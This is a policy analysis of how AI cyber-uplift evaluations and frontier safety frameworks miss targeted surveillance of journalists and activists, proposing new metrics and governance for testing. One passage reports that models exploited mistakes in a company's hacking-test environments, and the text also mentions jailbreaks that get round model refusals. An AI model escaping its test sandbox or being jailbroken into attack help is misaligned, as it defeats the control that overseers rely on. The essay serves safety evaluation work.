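Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can't recruit the attackers they most want to study, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. The tasks also stand in for real attacks. An unrealistic task can still test a skill that attackers need, so one interviewee went too far in asking of a cybersecurity study, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" But how much researchers can learn about attackers from a trial depends on how closely both its participants and its tasks resemble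 real attackers and their work.

RAND's participants are a poor match for the staff of an established spyware vendor. The vendor's exploit developers are far more skilled than RAND's technical participants, and they spend months on one target instead of eight hours. They can also run models without safeguards. The 24 experts in the reverse-engineering study are a closer match, but they used old models and spent about an hour on each program.

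Small gains that a trial would miss could also matter to a vendor. A 10% saving on NSO's reported $50 million research budget would be $5 million a year. Experts differ so much in speed that a trial with 24 of them would probably not detect a 10% saving. Recruiting several hundred exploit developers isn't realistic, because few people have the skills and many work for companies that would never let outsiders watch.

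A hack-for-hire crew may be closer in skill to RAND's participants, but its work is a poor match for the trial's tasks. Crews mostly get in by deceiving people, and none of RAND's challenges involved deceiving anyone. The trial might be better evidence on whether a crew could add technical attacks to its phishing. Even then, crew members have weeks to practise and are paid for results, so they might get more out of the same chatbot than a volunteer did in a day.

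A pay-to-play government that wanted to build its own tools might start with recruits like RAND's technical participants. The retest suggests that agents could now help such recruits finish challenges that RAND's participants couldn't finish in 2025. It doesn't show that the recruits could hack an up-to-date phone, which is far better protected than the systems in the challenges.

The results apply most directly to an NGO's neglected website or server. Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people can use AI to break into many systems that lack security updates, or will soon be able to. Someone with a grudge against a small environmental group may no longer need hacking skills or hired hackers to attack it, only an AI subscription and a way around the model's refusals.

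## Risk thresholds and what a fitting evaluation would measure

Test results protect people only if somebody acts on them. AI companies do this mainly through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing the most severe risks from their models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold back a release. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

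### From a test score to a decision

The two upper risk levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are High and Critical. The company doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Rising scores can prompt action earlier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High.

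OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company weighs evidence about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests that are easy to repeat, and sets a warning score in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then considers expert testing, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests themselves before making an overall judgement. When it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

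It did this in August 2026 with the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of internal results that it couldn't rule out Critical. It paused internal model work that didn't meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its agentic use for risky actions.

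Evaluations can therefore change what a company does within days, at least when the company has a test for the relevant ability. The main automated hacking tests don't measure whether a model can pick out a reporter's source from ten years of messages, so no score on them could lead a company to respond to that ability in a similar way.

### Which attackers, targets and harms count

Anthropic's hacking threshold is the hardest to compare with the others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, introduced to comply with a California law. The table uses the older wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded for Anthropic in January 2026. The table includes Microsoft as the fourth developer because Microsoft, unusually,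 names an expert attacker.

| Developer and level | Attacker | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | "Sophisticated destructive" attacks |
| OpenAI, High | Small organisations, in the Governance Framework | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or software with useful flaws | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, in the Governance Framework |
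| OpenAI, Critical | The model itself, with little or no human help | Many well-protected critical systems, or other hardened targets | As above |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Not specified | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or well-resourced experts | Major flaws, or hardened targets | Not specified |

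None of these thresholds mentions surveillance. Meta comes slightly closer with a threshold that covers damage to individuals, but only financial damage from fraud on a very large scale.

Some thresholds could still cover spyware development by accident. An up-to-date iPhone is a hardened target and an established spyware vendor is a well-resourced expert, so a model that gave such a vendor effective new ways into iPhones might cross Microsoft's Critical threshold, regardless of whom the vendor's customers hacked. This accidental coverage doesn't extend to a model that helped a hack-for-hire crew hold patient conversations or helped an agency read stolen mail. Microsoft mentions phishing only in its Medium tier, and there only for low-skilled attackers.

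The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. It suggests they may get less immediate value from AI. That may have been a good reason to leave them out when chatbots gave experts little help, but it is a weaker one now that models can build working browser exploits.

The wording is also too vague to show when a company would have to act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found that most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful. The Forum concedes the same problem with "significant" and "material", which is stronger evidence because its members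 wrote several of these frameworks. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

More precise thresholds are possible. To reach OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a model would have to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace. A company could commit to act if a model halved the cost of hacking a phone, but it would first need a way to measure that cost.

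### Could spying on journalists count as a catastrophe?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It also limits how the harm can occur, and counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

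New York's legislature originally set a similar threshold in the RAISE Act, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Spying on a few dozen journalists would almost certainly not meet either definition, because reading someone's messages is not in itself a death, an injury or a loss of property. Even if all 36 Al Jazeera staff hacked in 2020 had been seriously injured as a result, that would have been too few people to meet the threshold for casualties. To reach the financial threshold, their losses would have had to average about $28 million each.

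The number could exceed 50 if it included sources. If the phones of the 22 hacked El Faro staff had each exposed three people who were later killed or seriously hurt, the total would have been 66. But somebody would have to show that the AI model materially contributed, and that attacks on 66 people over months or years were a single incident. The condition about human oversight would be even harder to meet, because a government official normally chooses whom to hack. A government can therefore use AI to seriously harm many people without creating a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

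Companies' voluntary definitions don't fill this gap. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic gives no number, but its examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

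### The case for a high bar

Companies have good reasons to test for mass harm first. Realistic tests take a lot of expert time, and the experts who could test a model's ability to spy on journalists are often the same people who could test its ability to shut down hospitals. If they have time for only one test, it should probably be the one about hospitals.

A low threshold could also hurt defenders. Phone makers find and fix flaws with the same abilities that attackers use to exploit them. If the threshold were the ability to help hack one person, developers might have to restrict nearly every capable model, even for the people who fix those flaws. Google DeepMind makes a related point in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which argues against the most expensive protections for models that help with hacking, partly because defenders can use automation too.

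Companies can also act against surveillance without a catastrophic-risk threshold. Anthropic addresses less extreme harms through its usage policy, and it banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform. But a ban comes after somebody has misused the model, and Mali's government kept the platform. With a threshold, a company has to check before release whether its model can help with surveillance.

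### The case against

Legal definitions based on a single incident miss harm that builds up across many small ones. Suppose 100 governments each hack 35 people, the number documented in Jordan. That makes 3,500 victims, but no government has hacked more than 50. The Frontier Model Forum lists cumulative uplift as an open question. It has many novice attackers in mind, but many governments that each watch a few critics raise the same problem.

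Small improvements to AI can also add up, even if none of them seems important on its own. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the scale treats a jailbreak as severe only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, or saves them substantial skill, time or money. Helping someone find a now-famous software flaw would have been very serious before it became public, but adds nothing now that ordinary scanners can find it.

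This is a sensible way to judge one jailbreak but would be a poor way to judge a series of models. If each of five releases made an operation 15% cheaper than the one before, a company that acted only when a single release cut the cost by at least 20% would never act. The operation would still end up 56% cheaper (1 − 0.85⁵).

Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by defining its thresholds against a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, it may also consider whether a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for each company, since holding back a model may achieve little if attackers can use another. If every company reasons this way, though, none has to respond to the total change from that baseline.

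A lower tier would be a good compromise. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which call for a proportionate response to risks of significant but not severe harm. These levels don't yet cover hacking, but the company says it may add more. A similar tier for targeted surveillance could require a company to measure the risk, publish its findings and strengthen its safeguards, without automatically blocking a release. Testing would still take time, but the tier wouldn't keep useful models away from defenders.

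### Five things to measure

Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Spyware vendors, hack-for-hire crews and government analysts each have a different bottleneck, so a single hacking score can't represent all three.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing bottlenecks. Its list runs from planning an attack, including collecting information on particular targets, through zero-days, malware and moving through a network, to fully autonomous attacks. The list doesn't include making sense of stolen material.

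The table sets out what a fitting evaluation would measure and how close existing work comes.

| Measure | Nearest existing evaluation | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift for a stated attacker, against a stated baseline | The RAND trial, which compared two skill tiers with and without AI | Spyware vendors, hack-for-hire crews and government analysts |
| Total cost per successful operation | Google DeepMind's cost method, plus the AI Security Institute's figures for running a model | Wages, failed attempts and lost exploits |
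| People one operator can handle | The German phishing trial, which timed each message | Long conversations with many people, and reading the results |
| Success against realistic defences | FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware | The protections and support that civil society actually has |
| People exposed | SaferAI's harm model | Counts of victims, sources and contacts instead of dollars |

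The baseline is the easiest of these to get right, because developers already state one for other risks. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI of 2023 as an example baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. An evaluation of surveillance could report a comparison with a fixed year, which would show how much AI has changed the threat overall, and another with the models already on the market, which would show how much a new release adds.

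#### Cost per success

The cost per success is everything the attacker spends, divided by the number of operations that work:

Cost per success = (labour + computing + equipment and exploits) ÷ successful operations

Suppose a hypothetical crew makes 200 attempts. Without AI, each attempt takes $5 of labour, and the crew spends another $400 on equipment, for a total of $1,400. If four attempts succeed, each success costs $350. With AI, each attempt takes $1 of labour and $0.50 of computing, so the total falls to $700 with the same equipment. If four attempts still succeed, the cost per success halves to $175. If only two succeed, it is $350, the same as without AI.

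A test that reported only the $100 of computing would miss most of the cost in both cases. The same formula works for a vendor, but the analyst would have to divide the cost of each exploit among all the operations that used it and include the cost of replacing exploits that defenders discover.

#### People per operator

An operator's capacity depends on the slowest part of the work. Suppose one person can hold conversations with 200 targets a month but can read what comes back from only 20. An AI system that doubled the number of conversations would not change how many people the operator could spy on. One that tripled the reading speed would raise that number from 20 to 60.

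An evaluation should therefore measure each part separately and hold quality constant. An operator who uses AI to cover 60 people but misunderstands most of their messages hasn't tripled their useful capacity. The evaluation should also record wrong identifications, which matter to the people wrongly accused even if the attacker doesn't care.

#### Realistic defences

Several frameworks emphasise attacks on patched or hardened systems, and the Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what counts as state-of-the-art security. An evaluation for civil society needs to test models against weaker defences as well as the best ones. Many activists own outdated phones, and a model that could hack only those might not cross a threshold for hardened targets.

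An evaluation would be more useful if it reported results for at least two levels of protection: a recent phone with updates, Lockdown Mode and passkeys, and an old phone with none of these. A small NGO could also learn from the gap between them how much its free protections still help as models improve. Passkeys are likely to make the gap large for account theft, but the gap is harder to predict for zero-click attacks.

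Human defenders, such as help desks, are harder to include in a software test. Evaluators could instead run a trial, record how many participants report an attempt and how quickly, and use those results to estimate how long an operation would last before investigators noticed it.

#### People exposed

Counting the people exposed would also address a broader weakness in current frameworks. Murray and colleagues point out that companies measure what a model can do rather than the risk itself, so they can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether it is enough. If a company estimated the number of people exposed with and without a safeguard, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

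The count should separate people whose devices or accounts an attacker enters from people whose identity or messages the attacker then finds. Suppose an operation infects the devices of 40 reporters, each with 25 confidential sources. If a fifth of those 1,000 source entries are duplicates, the operation has 40 direct victims and exposes 800 sources. A safeguard that prevented half the infections would protect 20 reporters but perhaps fewer than 400 sources, because some sources also speak to reporters whose devices would still be infected. Adding reporters and sources together would hide this difference.

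These counts would still not show how badly each person suffers. An exposed source may lose a job in a country with independent courts but disappear in a country without them. Evaluators could report the counts by country or level of danger, but they would need advice from people who know what happens to exposed sources in each country.

### Testing without creating new victims

Consent is difficult because people who know they are in a phishing study are more careful than usual, but not telling them is unfair, particularly to activists who live with real attacks. Researchers can partly solve this by asking volunteers to agree to receive a deceptive message at some unspecified time in the coming months, and explaining everything afterwards. Even then, they should probably avoid recruiting people for whom a false alarm could be frightening or harmful.

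The owner's consent isn't enough for tests on the contents of a real phone, because a journalist can't agree on behalf of the hundreds of people who wrote to them. Evaluators should use invented people and messages, which also lets them score a model accurately because they know the right answers. But invented archives may be tidier than real ones, which would make a model look more capable than it is. A model might also behave differently if it detects that the people are fake.

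Evaluators also have to keep the model under control. Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests after a series of incidents in 2026. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that models had exploited mistakes the company made in configuring its test environments, though Anthropic says they didn't compromise outside systems through those mistakes. Anthropic then moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation. OpenAI is giving outside testers recommended security controls for such tests. A small university team or an NGO may be unable to put such controls in place, which is a reason to have different groups choose the scenarios and run the tests.

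#### Who sees the results

The totals give the public most of what it needs: the cost per success, the number of people per operator and the effect of each defence. Publishing these would give attackers little practical help. But evaluators should share the materials and the model's detailed output only with people who need them to check the work or fix a problem.

Outsiders then need some assurance that a company isn't using secrecy to hide bad news. Anthropic's rules for its risk reports partly address this. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. In an external review, independent experts with no financial interest in Anthropic receive a nearly complete version and publish their opinion, including on whether the redactions were justified. This procedure would suit a report on surveillance well, but such a report might not qualify, because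 Anthropic guarantees the review only for heavily redacted reports on models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

Companies routinely share the results of hacking evaluations with government agencies. This is sensible when the threat is a criminal gang or a hostile state, but governments are also the customers for mercenary spyware. An evaluation that showed in detail which models were best at sorting seized messages could help an agency choose one for that purpose. Evaluators should decide before testing which agencies will see the details, and tell the civil society groups that take part.

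#### Who sets the scenarios

Stelling and colleagues found that companies almost never seek outside guidance or public input on how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic did invite civil society to comment on its draft jailbreak scale, but only after developing it with its Glasswing partners. Commenting on a draft gives a group less influence than helping decide what it covers.

Groups such as Access Now, SMEX and the SHARE Foundation know things an AI company's security team probably doesn't, such as which phones activists use, which languages attackers write in and what happens after an arrest. They could specify the attacker, the target's circumstances and the outcomes that count as harm, all without seeing an exploit. They might well object to a definition of harm that requires 50 casualties in one incident.

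This would take time from organisations whose help desks are already busy, so somebody should pay them for it. Money from an AI company could make a group look less independent when it later criticised that company, and government money could be worse. A foundation or an industry fund that no single company controlled would be a better source, provided the groups kept the right to publish their disagreements.
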